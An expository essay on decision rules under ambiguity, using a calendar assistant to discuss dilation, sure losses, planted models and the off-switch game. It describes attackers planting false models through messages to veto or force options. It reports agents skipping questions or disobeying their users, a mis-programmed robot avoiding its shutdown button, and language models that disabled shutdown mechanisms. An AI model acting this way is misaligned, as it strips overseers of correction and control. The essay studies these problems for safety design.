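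Dilation can cost the assistant money. Suppose a firm charges a fee worth 1 unit of utility to reserve evening rooms and the same fee to cancel them. Before the colleague speaks, the assistant values the move at 2 and pays to reserve. Afterwards, whatever the colleague said, it values the move at −6 and pays to cancel. The calendar is back where it started and the assistant has lost 2 units. The firm can do this without knowing anything about the employee, provided it makes sure that somebody of unknown reliability speaks between the two payments.

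An assistant that foresees its change of mind can avoid this loss. Suppose there are no fees. The assistant knows that it will leave the calendar alone (worth 0) if it hears the answer before choosing, and move the meetings (worth 2) if it doesn't. So it would pay up to 2 not to hear the answer, a case of information aversion. The colleague can then make money by threatening to tell it the answer. Past payments don't affect the comparison, so the colleague can repeat the threat the next day, unless the assistant also foresees the repeated demands.

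Under max-min, the assistant will still choose to hear an answer that is reliable enough. If it knows that the colleague is right at least 70% of the time, it can plan to move the meetings after a yes and leave them after a no. That plan is worth at least 0.5 × (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 6) = 2.6, which is more than 2, so the assistant chooses to hear the answer. The break-even reliability is 62.5%.

### What happens under the other two rules

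An assistant that averages must assign probabilities to r. If it expects the colleague to be right 90% of the time, a yes raises the value of the move to 8.4 and a no lowers it to −4.4. It would act only on a yes, for an expected 0.5 × 8.4 = 4.2, so the answer is worth 2.2 to it. The statistician I. J. Good proved that such an agent never expects to lose by receiving free information before it decides. *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (Wasserman and Seidenfeld, 1994) points out that dilation conflicts with this result.

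Good's theorem measures gains by the agent's own probabilities, which may be arbitrary. Grünwald and Halpern also consider a doctor who spreads probability evenly over every possible link between address and disease. If the overall chance of tuberculosis is known to be 45%, their formula implies that a single earlier tuberculosis patient from a neighbourhood raises the estimate for the next patient from there to 52%, which reverses the diagnosis. They find that, with small samples, an agent using a convenient prior like this can do worse than one that ignores the information.

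The exponential smooth rule has a milder form of the max-min problem. Suppose the assistant gives equal weight to two models, one in which the colleague is always right and one in which the colleague is always wrong. Before the answer, both models value the move at 2, so its score is 2 at any θ. After the answer, one model values it at 10 and the other at −6. At θ = 10, the score falls to about −0.9, so the assistant would pay up to 0.9 to cancel. At θ = 20, the score falls only to 0.4, so the assistant would keep the rooms if cancelling cost anything, but it would sell a reservation for 0.5 just after buying it for 1.5.

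### The dispute over refusing information

Al-Najjar and Weinstein use such cases to argue further against the popular choices in Ellsberg's urn problem. They call a choice rational if a person would not regret it after seeing a full analysis of it. They think the implications of the popular choices would embarrass people once decisions come in sequence.

Their most striking example uses the earlier urn, which has 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow in unknown proportion. Before the draw, a bettor can pay 3 for a bet that wins 10 if the ball is yellow. The bettor then learns whether it is yellow. If it isn't, the bettor guesses black or red and wins 10 if the guess is right. The table shows the lowest expected payoff of each plan.

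| Plan | Lowest expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Don't pay, choose black | 3.3 |
| Don't pay, choose red | 0 |
| Pay 3, choose black | 0.3 |
| Pay 3, choose red | 3.7 |

A max-min bettor pays the fee and plans to choose red, because red and yellow together have a known chance of two thirds. If the fee were above 10/3, the bettor would not pay and would choose black. But by the time the bettor chooses a colour, the ball isn't yellow, so the yellow prize is out of reach, and the fee can't be recovered. The remaining choice is the same whether or not the bettor paid. A bettor who sticks to the best plan therefore lets an irrelevant past cost decide the colour, which is the sunk cost fallacy.

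A bettor who instead reconsiders after learning that the ball isn't yellow will switch to black. The chance of black is then somewhere between one third and one, so black guarantees an expected 3.3 and red guarantees nothing. The bettor no longer wants to carry out the plan that was best in advance, which economists call dynamic inconsistency. Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that a bettor who doesn't foresee the switch can pay a small fee and end up with exactly what was available for free.

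A bettor who does foresee it may prefer not to learn whether the ball is yellow. Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare this with a statistician who refuses to look at some of the data. They accept that people sometimes have good reason to limit their own options, such as to influence an opponent in a game or to resist a craving for cigarettes. But the bettor is only guarding against a way of reasoning that the bettor could change.

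In *Two out of three ain't bad*, a 2009 reply in the same journal issue, the economist Marciano Siniscalchi argues that the bettor who avoids the information is weighing its value against the value of commitment. Someone who prefers an even chance of 10 to a certain 2 does not necessarily like risk, because the gamble also pays more on average. Similarly, refusing to learn the colour does not show a dislike of information, because learning it also means choosing later, with different preferences.

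Siniscalchi adapts the example to separate the value of information from the loss caused by being unable to commit. A bettor can back "black or yellow", which guarantees an expected 3.3, or "red", which guarantees nothing. A bettor who first learns whether the ball is yellow could take the yellow prize if it is and back red if it isn't, which guarantees an expected 6.7. The information is therefore worth 3.3 to a bettor who can commit to that plan. A bettor who can't commit will switch to black on learning that the ball isn't yellow, which brings the guarantee back to 3.3 and exactly cancels the value of the information.

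If the assistant can commit to a plan in advance, information never has a negative value, because one available plan is to ignore it. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) defines the value of information as the gain from being able to choose in advance what to do after each possible observation, and proves that perfect information never has a negative value under max-min. If the assistant could learn for certain whether Want or Pressure was true, it could guarantee an expected 0.5 × 10 = 5 instead of 2.

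Siniscalchi summarises the conflict by saying that an agent can fully have only two of three properties: freedom to hold any attitude to ambiguity, freedom to ignore events that can no longer happen, and the ability to carry out its plans. An agent that maximises expected utility gives up the first. An agent that keeps the first must give up at least part of one of the others. Al-Najjar and Weinstein refuse to do this, which Siniscalchi sees as a preference about theories that other people need not share.

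Siniscalchi's reply is convincing about people who have thought their preferences through and still hold them. But a designer choosing preferences for a machine can consider the drawbacks of each. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's examples remain useful for that choice because they show what the drawbacks are.

### Repairs and their costs

The assistant can avoid the sure loss by planning ahead, but it may then give something up to avoid information. This affects human oversight too, because a person's answer is also information of uncertain reliability.

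The economists Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff propose that the agent stick to its original plan and adjust its beliefs to fit. After each observation, it discards the models that would make it change its mind. The assistant could keep the evening rooms by considering only values of r above 0.375 after a yes, and only values below 0.625 after a no. It never takes the sure loss, but its view of the colleague's reliability depends on which answer the colleague gave, only because one of its plans requires it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that beliefs should change only in response to facts.

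Siniscalchi also dislikes this approach but accepts that it is coherent. In Siniscalchi's example, an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are black and at most 30 are red. If the ball drawn isn't yellow, the bettor bets on black or red. If a yellow ball would have paid nothing, the bettor updates every model and regards the odds of black against red as ambiguous. If a yellow ball would have paid 1 and the bettor had planned to bet on red, the bettor discards every model except the one with equal numbers of each colour, and the ambiguity disappears. The bettor has the same information about the urn in both cases, which differ only in a prize that is no longer available.

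Another repair, from Epstein and the economist Martin Schneider, is to use only model sets that are closed under updating. Such a set must contain every model built by taking the chance of each answer from one member, the chances after a yes from another and the chances after a no from a third. In one of the assistant's original models, the colleague is always wrong, so a yes means Pressure, and in another the colleague is always right, so a no means Pressure. Closing the set adds a model that combines what a yes means in the first with what a no means in the second, so that Pressure is true whatever the colleague says. The move is then worth −6 from the start, and the assistant never reserves the rooms. Its choices are consistent and nobody can profit from them, but it has discarded the survey's finding that the odds are even, and it passes up an option that it had good evidence was worth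 2.

*Dynamic consistency and ambiguity* (Hill, 2020) tries to remove the conflict by arguing that the consistency of an agent's plans should be judged against the situations the agent expects to face. In Hill's example, an investor in a drug company has preferences like those in Ellsberg's problem. Critics call her inconsistent because her choice would change if she learned that the drug's performance was not bad. But she may think that the company could announce something else, or nothing. Her advance preference then needs to agree with her later choice in only some of those cases, so there is no contradiction.

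Hill also argues that an agent with consistent plans turns down information only when accepting it would mean losing other information. If the investor already expects to learn whether the drug's performance is regular, she will always accept a report on whether it is bad as an addition, but she may refuse it as a replacement. This is a sensible account of the investor, but it helps the assistant less, because the assistant expects only a yes or a no. If an agent would decline the move after either answer, Hill's condition still requires it to decline the move beforehand.

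*Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) shows that dilation depends on the updating rule. In an example of a fight between two people whose chances of winning are unknown, Dempster's rule, an older method of combining evidence, leaves the range of probabilities unchanged whatever the agent observes. But choosing a rule also means choosing an assumption about how the missing information arises, and the assistant can't tell from the colleague's remark which assumption is right.

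### Carrying forward what might have happened

Infra-Bayesianism, a framework from AI alignment research, keeps the worst-case rule but changes what the agent remembers. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, a post by Diffractor with Vanessa Kosoy, explains the idea with a fair coin. The agent sees the coin land, then says "heads" or "tails". In one possible environment, Copy, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the other, Reverse Heads, it earns 0.5 whenever the coin lands tails. When the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

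Saying "tails" when the coin lands tails is best. If the coin lands heads, either word could earn 0 or 1, so an agent that considers only the present sees no difference between them. Before the toss, though, always saying "tails" was worth at least 0.5, while naming whichever side came up was worth only 0.25 in Reverse Heads. The agent can recover this difference by remembering that the tails branch contributed 0.5 to its expected reward in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse Heads.

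Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, give the update as a formula. Each model consists of a weighted probability distribution λμ and a number b, the offset. When the agent observes an event L, the model becomes

(λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g)),

where L equals 1 on histories that fit the observation and 0 on the others, and g is the utility of a whole history. The first part keeps only the histories that fit. The second adds to the offset the expected utility of everything the observation has ruled out. The agent then rescales the results and picks the option with the best worst case.

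Suppose the assistant had planned to move the meetings after either answer, and the colleague says yes. The totals below, for three values of r, omit the rescaling, which doesn't affect the choice.

| Reliability r | Carried forward from "no" | Total if it moves the meetings | Total if it leaves them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | −3 | 2 | −3 |

Moving the meetings scores 2 at every reliability, while leaving them could score −3. The assistant carries out its plan, incurs no penalty for cancelling, and has no reason to avoid the colleague.

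The method has its own drawbacks. The assistant has to know what it would have done after a no. If it had planned to leave the calendar alone in that case, nothing would carry forward, and moving the meetings after a yes would score −3 at worst, so it would leave them alone after a yes as well. Its choice therefore still depends on an event that didn't happen, a dependence that troubled both sides of the 2009 exchange. The assistant also can't compute the offset without a utility function, so its updating depends on what it values as well as what it has seen. Aryal and colleagues have built a working agent for small problems, including a test with two gambling machines, but extending it to large sets of models remains an open problem.

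### What a sure loss proves

Both sides agree that an agent is irrational if its choices guarantee a loss it could have avoided. The max-min assistant does this when it pays to reserve and then pays again to cancel. Sure-loss arguments are weaker against an agent that foresees its choices, since it can refuse the first trade. The philosopher Adam Elga defended a principle about sequences of choices and argued that only agents with precise probabilities can satisfy it. Chandler disputes that argument in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*. It therefore remains open whether using sets of probabilities is irrational, but there is a strong case against updating them carelessly.

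An assistant that averages over its models can be safe from sure losses and still lose to a seller who knows more than it does. Suppose it gives Want its original weight of 0.7. It then values the full move at 5.2 and would pay 5 for the rooms. If the seller knows that the employee dislikes evenings, the assistant loses 5 on the rooms and 6 on the move, even though it expected to gain and no sequence of trades would have exposed a contradiction in its beliefs. Researchers who favour infra-Bayesianism also think that averaging is open to harmful bets, and *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* includes a thought experiment about "Dutch-booking" Bayesians, which means offering them a set of bets that guarantees them a loss.

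The repair that ignores the colleague can also fail if a seller knows more than the assistant. Suppose the colleague is always right, and the seller offers the rooms only after the colleague says no. The correct value of the move is then −6, but an assistant that ignores the answer values it at 2, pays 1 for it, and loses 7 in total every time. When Grünwald and Halpern argue for ignoring information, they assume that the stakes don't depend on what the agent observed. They find that without this assumption, the best policy can depend on the kind of opponent the agent faces.

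### Planting a model

Al-Najjar and Weinstein observe that an ambiguity-averse person acts as if playing a game against an opponent who sets the odds. That opponent has to choose from a fixed set of models. An attacker who can add models to the set has much more power over a max-min agent.

Suppose an option is worth 0 under every model. Someone then adds a model with a weight of only 0.001, in which the option is worth −100. Averaging now values it at 0.001 × (−100) = −0.1. Max-min values it at −100. The smooth rule with θ = 10 gives

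−10 ln(0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × exp(10)) ≈ −31.

The smooth rule is so sensitive because exp(10) is about 22,000, which outweighs the tiny probability. At θ = 100, the score would be only −0.2. But the attacker also chooses the size of the loss. At θ = 10, raising the loss from 100 to 200 lowers the score by a further 100 but the average by only 0.1.

Huge gains have the opposite effect. Suppose cancelling all the employee's meetings is worth −5 under both Want and Pressure, and someone plants a model with a weight of 0.001 in which it is worth 20,000. Averaging gives cancellation a value of 0.999 × (−5) + 0.001 × 20,000, or about 15, which is more than anything else on her calendar. Philosophers call this kind of demand Pascal's mugging. Max-min still gives cancellation −5. The smooth rule gives it about −4.99, and even an infinite gain would not raise that score noticeably, because the term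 exp(−U/θ) can't fall below zero.

An attacker can also delete models or change their weights. The next table shows the assistant's choice after each change, starting from weights of 0.7 on Want and 0.3 on Pressure. Added models have a weight of 0.001, and the optional slots are available again.

| Change to the model set | Averaging | Smooth rule, θ = 10 | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | move all | slots | slots |
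| Raise the weight on Want to 0.76 | move all | move all | slots |
| Lower the weight on Want to 0.53 | slots | slots | slots |
| Delete Pressure | move all | move all | move all |
| Add: any change to the calendar is worth −100 | move all | change nothing | change nothing |
| Add: the slots and no change are worth −100, the full move −6 | move all | move all | move all |
| Add: cancelling everything is worth 20,000, otherwise as Pressure | cancel all | slots | slots |

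Changing the weights doesn't affect max-min, but anyone who can add a model can veto any option. They can also force the most drastic option by making the gentler ones look disastrous. A planted model barely affects averaging unless its numbers are enormous. The smooth rule is vulnerable to losses in a planted model and, when two options have similar scores, to small changes in the weights.

If the assistant builds new models from messages it reads, an attacker might be able to do this without breaking into it, for example by sending a false report that evening meetings have made someone ill.

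Limiting the range of utilities makes planted models much weaker under two of the rules. If utilities must lie between −10 and 10, a planted model with a weight of 0.001 can lower the value of the option worth 0 to −0.01 under averaging and to about −0.02 under the smooth rule with θ = 10. Under max-min, the same model can still lower that option's value to −10.

A max-min agent needs some control over which models enter the set, and Cohen and Hutter's β provides some by leaving out the least probable models. With β at 0.95, the set would contain only Want and Pressure, and a planted model would stay out until its weight reached 0.05. The same cut-off would also exclude a true warning with a weight of 0.04. The designer can't tell a forged warning from a real one by weight alone, and so also needs a way to check where each model came from.

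## Whether each rule gives an agent reason to defer to people

If someone has tampered with the assistant's models, or its designer left out the right one, a person who can veto its plans may still prevent harm. The veto helps only if the assistant submits its plans and accepts the person's decision. An agent that expects to do better without supervision has a reason to avoid it. Some alignment researchers have tried to remove that reason by making the agent unsure of what people want.

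### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot whose only goal is to maximise a person's utility. The robot is considering an action worth U to her. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

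Suppose she allows the action exactly when U is at least zero. Waiting then yields U or 0, whichever is larger. The larger of two numbers is never below either of them, so

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better alternative. The robot therefore never expects to lose by waiting, and it expects to gain if it thinks U could be either positive or negative.

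If the calendar assistant could only move all the meetings or change nothing, moving them without asking would be worth 5.2. If the employee knows what she wants and says so, proposing the move would be worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The difference of 1.8 is the expected harm that her refusal would prevent, 0.3 × 6.

Waiting for the human can be better for the robot than either acting immediately or switching itself off because her decision depends on U, the action's value to her. If lightning switched the robot off at random, the shutdown would give it no information about the action, and waiting could never be better than both alternatives. The gain from waiting grows with the robot's uncertainty about U and shrinks as the action's expected value moves away from zero.

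Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their proof to I. J. Good's theorem on free information. Suppose an agent can learn which of several events E has happened before it chooses an option f. Learning first is worth

Σ P(E) max_f E[f | E],

and choosing now is worth max_f Σ P(E) E[f | E]. The first quantity can't be smaller, because an agent that has learned which event happened can still pick the option it would have picked anyway.

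In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) lists the theorem's assumptions. The information must be free and must leave the agent's options and utilities unchanged. The agent must also maximise expected utility and be certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Even a simple question can violate these conditions, because proposing something to a person may change what they want.

### A confident agent and a fallible person

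Neth takes an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI assistant called Rob considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18.

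Now suppose Rob is more confident and puts the value between −10 and 90. Booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Rob still does better by asking, but only just. If Alice's answer is wrong with probability e, because Rob mishears her or because she is fooling herself, asking is worth

0.9(1 − e) × 45 − 0.1e × 5 = 40.5 − 41e.

Once e exceeds about 1.2%, Rob does better by booking without asking. A still more confident Rob would tolerate even fewer errors.

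Good's theorem still holds here, because it is about learning an answer, which an agent can then ignore. An agent that defers has to accept the answer. At an error rate of 2%, Rob would book even after Alice said no, since her no is fairly likely to be a mistake. Listening to her therefore doesn't change Rob's decision or leave Rob worse off, but obeying her makes Rob slightly worse off by its own estimate.

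Neth concludes more broadly that whether an agent defers depends on its prior probabilities, which may be just as hard to get right as the reward function. Designers made agents uncertain about the reward function because they couldn't write down the right one and hoped that a deferring agent would make up for their mistakes. For the calendar assistant, again leaving out the optional slots, a weight of 0.7 on Want makes asking worthwhile as long as the employee's error rate is below about 20%. At a weight of 0.99, the limit is 0.6%. If an engineer chose 0.99 without evidence, the assistant may stop asking because of that guess.

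Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also allow for human error, and give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. They assume that the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from waiting is then

σ² × (average rise in her chance of allowing the action per unit of U) − |μ| × (chance that she overrules the robot's best guess).

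The first term is large when the robot is very uncertain and the person responds strongly to what is good for her. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if she overruled it at random.

Designers could increase the first term by making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that this makes the robot less useful, especially if it has many possible actions. They also note that the robot in their game can learn about the person's preferences only from her. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

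### What each rule would pay for an answer

The proof for the off-switch game doesn't need probabilities. Under every model, waiting for a person who knows U is at least as good as either acting or switching off, so none of the three rules can rank waiting below either alternative.

Yet a max-min agent that allows any weights on its models never strictly prefers waiting to both acting and switching off. If the action is harmful under some model, waiting and switching off both have a worst-case value of 0. If it is harmful under none, waiting and acting have the same worst-case value. So if having to ask a person makes waiting even slightly less valuable, the agent will not wait.

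The optional slots give the assistant another reason not to ask. The table shows the score of its best plan in three situations, starting from a weight of 0.7 on Want.

| Rule | No question | Truthful answer, all options open | Full move submitted, a refusal means no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 5.2 (move all) | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| Smooth rule, θ = 10 | 3.0 (slots) | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| Max-min | 1 (slots) | 1 | 0 |

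If the assistant gets a truthful answer while all options are open, it moves the meetings if Want is true and offers the slots if Pressure is true. That answer is worth 2.1 under averaging, about 3.4 under the smooth rule, and nothing under max-min. It is worth more under the smooth rule than under averaging because, without an answer, the smooth rule's aversion to ambiguity leads the assistant to offer the slots. Under max-min, the answer has no value because Pressure is the worst model for every plan worth considering, and if Pressure is true, the assistant can do no better than offer the slots, as it would have done anyway. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent had a similar problem and needed a separate rule for consulting its mentor.

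If a refusal means that nothing changes, the max-min assistant offers the slots rather than submitting the full move, since the slots guarantee 1 and the submission guarantees 0. This doesn't harm the employee, but if she loves evening meetings, she never gets the chance to say so. The smooth rule leads to the same choice when θ is below about 2.2.

The result changes if the max-min assistant considers only weights on Want between 0.6 and 0.8. Submitting the full move then guarantees an expected value of at least 6, and moving the meetings without asking guarantees at least 3.6. Submitting beats the slots whenever the lowest weight on Want is above 1/7. A max-min agent can therefore have a strong reason to defer if it has some trustworthy information about the odds.

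An answer can even be worth more under max-min than under averaging. For the employee who may be having medical treatment in the mornings, inaction leads to a loss of 12 under Need, and moving the meetings leads to a loss of 6 under Pressure. A truthful answer would let the assistant avoid both losses. With a weight of 0.1 on Need, the answer is worth 1.4 under averaging, about 2.3 under the smooth rule with θ = 10, and 6 under max-min. It is valuable under max-min because different options have different worst-case models. For the same reason, the max-min agent with two possible utility functions preferred to follow its clue.

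*Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) shows that information has diminishing returns for max-min agents that fix a plan before they observe anything. Each further amount adds no more to the guaranteed payoff than the one before. So if a small amount of well-chosen information is worth nothing to such an agent, a perfect answer is worth nothing either.

An agent that reapplies the worst-case rule after each answer can be worse off for hearing the answer, as the max-min assistant was when a colleague of unknown reliability spoke. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) describes a class of ambiguity in which more informative evidence is always at least as valuable as less informative evidence, even for this kind of agent. The colleague's remark must fall outside that class, so a designer who wants a max-min agent to listen to people has to consider what the agent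 knows about the reliability of their answers.

### When Pressure also produces the yes

These figures assume that the employee's answer reveals the truth, which it may not do if Pressure is the right model.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, work out the value of waiting for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. Their approach implies that an averaging agent should wait rather than act when

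P(harmful) × P(she refuses if harmful) × average harm

is greater than

P(beneficial) × P(she refuses if beneficial) × average benefit.

The first product is the harm that her refusals prevent, and the second is the benefit lost when she refuses. Suppose the employee refuses one proposal in ten under either model, as her record suggests. Her refusals would then prevent a harm of 0.3 × 0.1 × 6 = 0.18 and lose a benefit of 0.7 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.7. The averaging assistant expects to lose 0.52 by asking, so it moves her meetings without asking. An assistant that uses either max-min or the smooth rule with θ = 10 offers her the slots instead.

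Requiring the averaging assistant to ask would hardly help her. If Pressure is true, she still says yes 90% of the time, so asking only reduces her expected loss from 6 to 5.4. Her yes also leaves the assistant's weight on Want at 0.7.

A lemma in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) covers a related case, in which the observer knows the person almost never makes mistakes. If her action would be optimal under either of two goals, seeing it can't make the observer certain which goal is hers. For example, yes might be the only sensible answer under one goal, while yes and no are equally sensible under the other. If the observer starts with even odds, a yes raises the first goal's probability only to two thirds.

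A better way of asking could change this. Someone the employee trusts might show her both calendars in private, without marking either as the assistant's suggestion. If she then refused the full move 60% of the time under Pressure and still 10% of the time under Want, asking would be worth 5.58 to the averaging assistant, compared with 5.2 for acting. With the Want rate held at 10%, asking is better than acting if she refuses more than about 39% of the time under Pressure. A manager could hold the veto instead, but only a manager who knows how the employee feels about evenings would do better than she does.

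### Agents with the wrong models

An agent that learns about people may come to think it knows better than they do. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a person who repeatedly gives orders to a robot. The robot uses her orders to estimate what she wants, then either obeys or does something else. Milli and colleagues prove that the best robot is blindly obedient only if the person never makes mistakes. Otherwise it does better by sometimes disobeying, since an obedient robot carries out her mistaken orders too. In their simulations, the robot obeyed less as it learned more, until it followed only the orders that were best for her.

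This is welcome only if the robot's models are right. Milli and colleagues find that a robot whose model omits something the person cares about obeys too little, while one whose model includes irrelevant features obeys more. They therefore suggest giving robots models that are too complex rather than too simple. This favours a large model set for the calendar assistant, because if it considered only Want, it would treat every refusal as a slip.

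They also suggest how a robot could detect a flaw in its model. A robot that estimates her preferences by maximum likelihood, picking the values that make her orders most probable, should obey almost all her first orders. If its estimates favor disobeying them, its model is probably missing something, and it should become more obedient.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a programming error can remove any reason for a robot to defer. In Carey's game, a safe action is worth 1, and a risky one is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows which. There is a 10% chance that the programmers have made a sign error that leads the robot to believe the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. The robot then takes the risky action even if she orders it to shut down, because either value would make that action better than the safe one or shutting down. In 5%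 of games, the robot has this error and the risky action is worth −50, which produces an average loss of 2.5 across all games. No game can earn her more than 2, so she expects to lose overall.

If the programmers instead hard-code the robot to obey shutdown orders, she can ask for the safe action and stop the robot if it does anything else, which gives her an expected gain of 0.9. But if the faulty robot finds a way to avoid the states in which the button works, the loss returns. A large reward for shutting down doesn't solve this, because even a correctly programmed robot would then switch off at the first opportunity. Carey also considers giving the robot, on shutdown, the same reward it expected from carrying on. This works if avoiding the button slightly reduces the robot's expected reward, but fails if avoiding it increases that reward even slightly.

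Carey concludes that shutdown should rest on weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small, verified piece of code. The argument applies to all three decision rules. If an attacker deletes Pressure from the calendar assistant's models, the assistant expects no benefit under any rule from asking before it moves every meeting.

### When the agent and the person know different things

The original off-switch game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In one example, an assistant has code that will delete files for a user. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is the older or newer type. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

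| Operating system | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to allow the code only on version 2.0, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. She can then infer from being asked that the code is newer. So even an assistant that shares her goals and knows that she is rational should sometimes act without asking her.

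Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can safely leave every decision to a person who knows everything it knows. When the person knows only some of it, giving them more information can make the assistant defer less. In another variant of the example, the assistant always asks a user who knows only the first digit of her system's version number. Once she knows the full number, the best assistant runs one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Giving the assistant less information can also make it ask less often.

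Asking too often can make each question less useful. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) includes a case where the agent does best by asking only about suspect proposals. If it asks about every proposal, the person can't tell which ones are suspect and may stop good ones too. If the calendar assistant sought approval for every change, it might teach the employee to click yes without reading.

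### Why the agent has to keep its uncertainty

Many machine learning systems give a single best estimate of what someone wants. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that such a system never does best by deferring to a person who sometimes makes mistakes. The system treats its estimate as certain, so by its own calculation, deferring only adds a chance that the person will choose the worse option.

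In the calendar example, suppose the employee would refuse the full move 10% of the time under Want and 60% under Pressure. An averaging assistant that keeps both models values asking at 5.58 and acting at 5.2, so it asks. A system that stores only the average value, 5.2, and the overall approval rate, 75%, values asking at 0.75 × 5.2 = 3.9, so it acts. Both expect the same benefit from the move and the same refusal rate, but only the assistant with two models can account for her refusals being concentrated where the move would hurt her.

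Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned from 30 error-prone choices. The robot never deferred when it used a single best estimate. It sometimes deferred when it used any of three approximate measures of its own uncertainty, and all three led to similar decisions. Uncertainty is necessary for deference but doesn't guarantee it. For example, the averaging assistant keeps both models in every example, but it doesn't ask when the employee approves 90% of the time under each.

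A robot defers less often when it is penalised for asking. With any penalty at all, a robot without uncertainty won't defer even to a person who makes no mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues advise people who value their role as supervisors not to penalise the robot for asking.

They also reply to Neth's worry about misleading answers, arguing that the person has no incentive to deceive an assistant whose only goal is to serve her. This is a good answer to strategic lying, but it doesn't cover the employee who says yes because refusing is uncomfortable.

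### People who can't compare the options

Some apparent mistakes may come from the way a system asks its questions. Suppose an all-evening calendar would give an employee 6 more units of free mornings and 4 fewer of family time, and she has no settled view of how to trade one for the other. If the assistant insists on an answer, she has to pick a weight w for her mornings, leaving 1 − w for family time, and she says yes if 6w > 4(1 − w), which means w > 0.4. If w is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7 on a given day, she says yes on 75% of days and no on the rest.

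She looks to the assistant like someone with a single preference who chooses wrongly a quarter of the time. Benavoli and colleagues prove a similar result for a related model, in which the apparent error is larger when a choice involves a trade-off. A system with a single estimate would then conclude that asking her isn't worthwhile, even though she fully understands both options.

One proposal is to let people answer that they can't compare the options. Decision theorists call such preferences incomplete. The system then learns several utility functions for the same person and treats one option as better only if it wins under a rule that takes all of them into account. Under this approach, no alternative is clearly better than deferring to a rational person. This is weaker than the original result because there may also be no alternative that is clearly worse, which would leave the system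 no reason to prefer deferring.

Benavoli and colleagues call current alignment methods flawed from the start because developers usually make raters choose between two responses. Their proof shows that forced choices can make a reasonable person look careless. The damage depends on how often raters face options they can't compare, which the proof doesn't establish.

### Giving shutdown instructions absolute priority

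Benavoli and colleagues treat shutdown separately. They want a robot that never blocks a shutdown its user has ordered, never causes one she hasn't ordered, and otherwise does its job well. A designer might try adding a bonus to the robot's utility for obeying the user's instruction, whether to shut down or keep running. The bonus must be larger than anything the robot could gain by disobeying.

No finite bonus for obeying a shutdown order is always large enough. Suppose the bonus is 100, and a system that manages many calendars gains 10 for each one it rearranges. If ignoring the order lets it finish eleven more calendars, the gain of 110 outweighs the bonus. An infinite bonus would also fail, because every compliant plan would have infinite value and the system couldn't rank good plans above bad ones.

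Benavoli and colleagues' solution is a lexicographic utility. The system first compares plans by whether they comply with the instruction, and considers their other benefits only to break ties. Such preferences are non-Archimedean, meaning that no amount of other benefits can outweigh compliance. Benavoli and colleagues advise designers to build in the priority on compliance and let the system learn only how to rank the other benefits. Otherwise, if most of the training examples came from people who wanted the system to stay on, it might learn to prefer staying on regardless of what its user said.

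Absolute priorities are awkward when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues point out that a robot with an absolute rule against killing might refuse to drive, because any car journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. They think shutdown is an easier case, since the instruction is clear and engineers can prepare for what follows, much as a pilot takes over when an autopilot switches off. But a system that puts its chance of complying with a shutdown instruction above everything else might neglect its work to keep checking that its off switch is connected.

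Stating the priority in a prompt does not ensure that an agent will follow it. Benavoli and colleagues cite tests by Schlatter and colleagues in which several language models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most of the models resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, which usually takes precedence over the user's messages.

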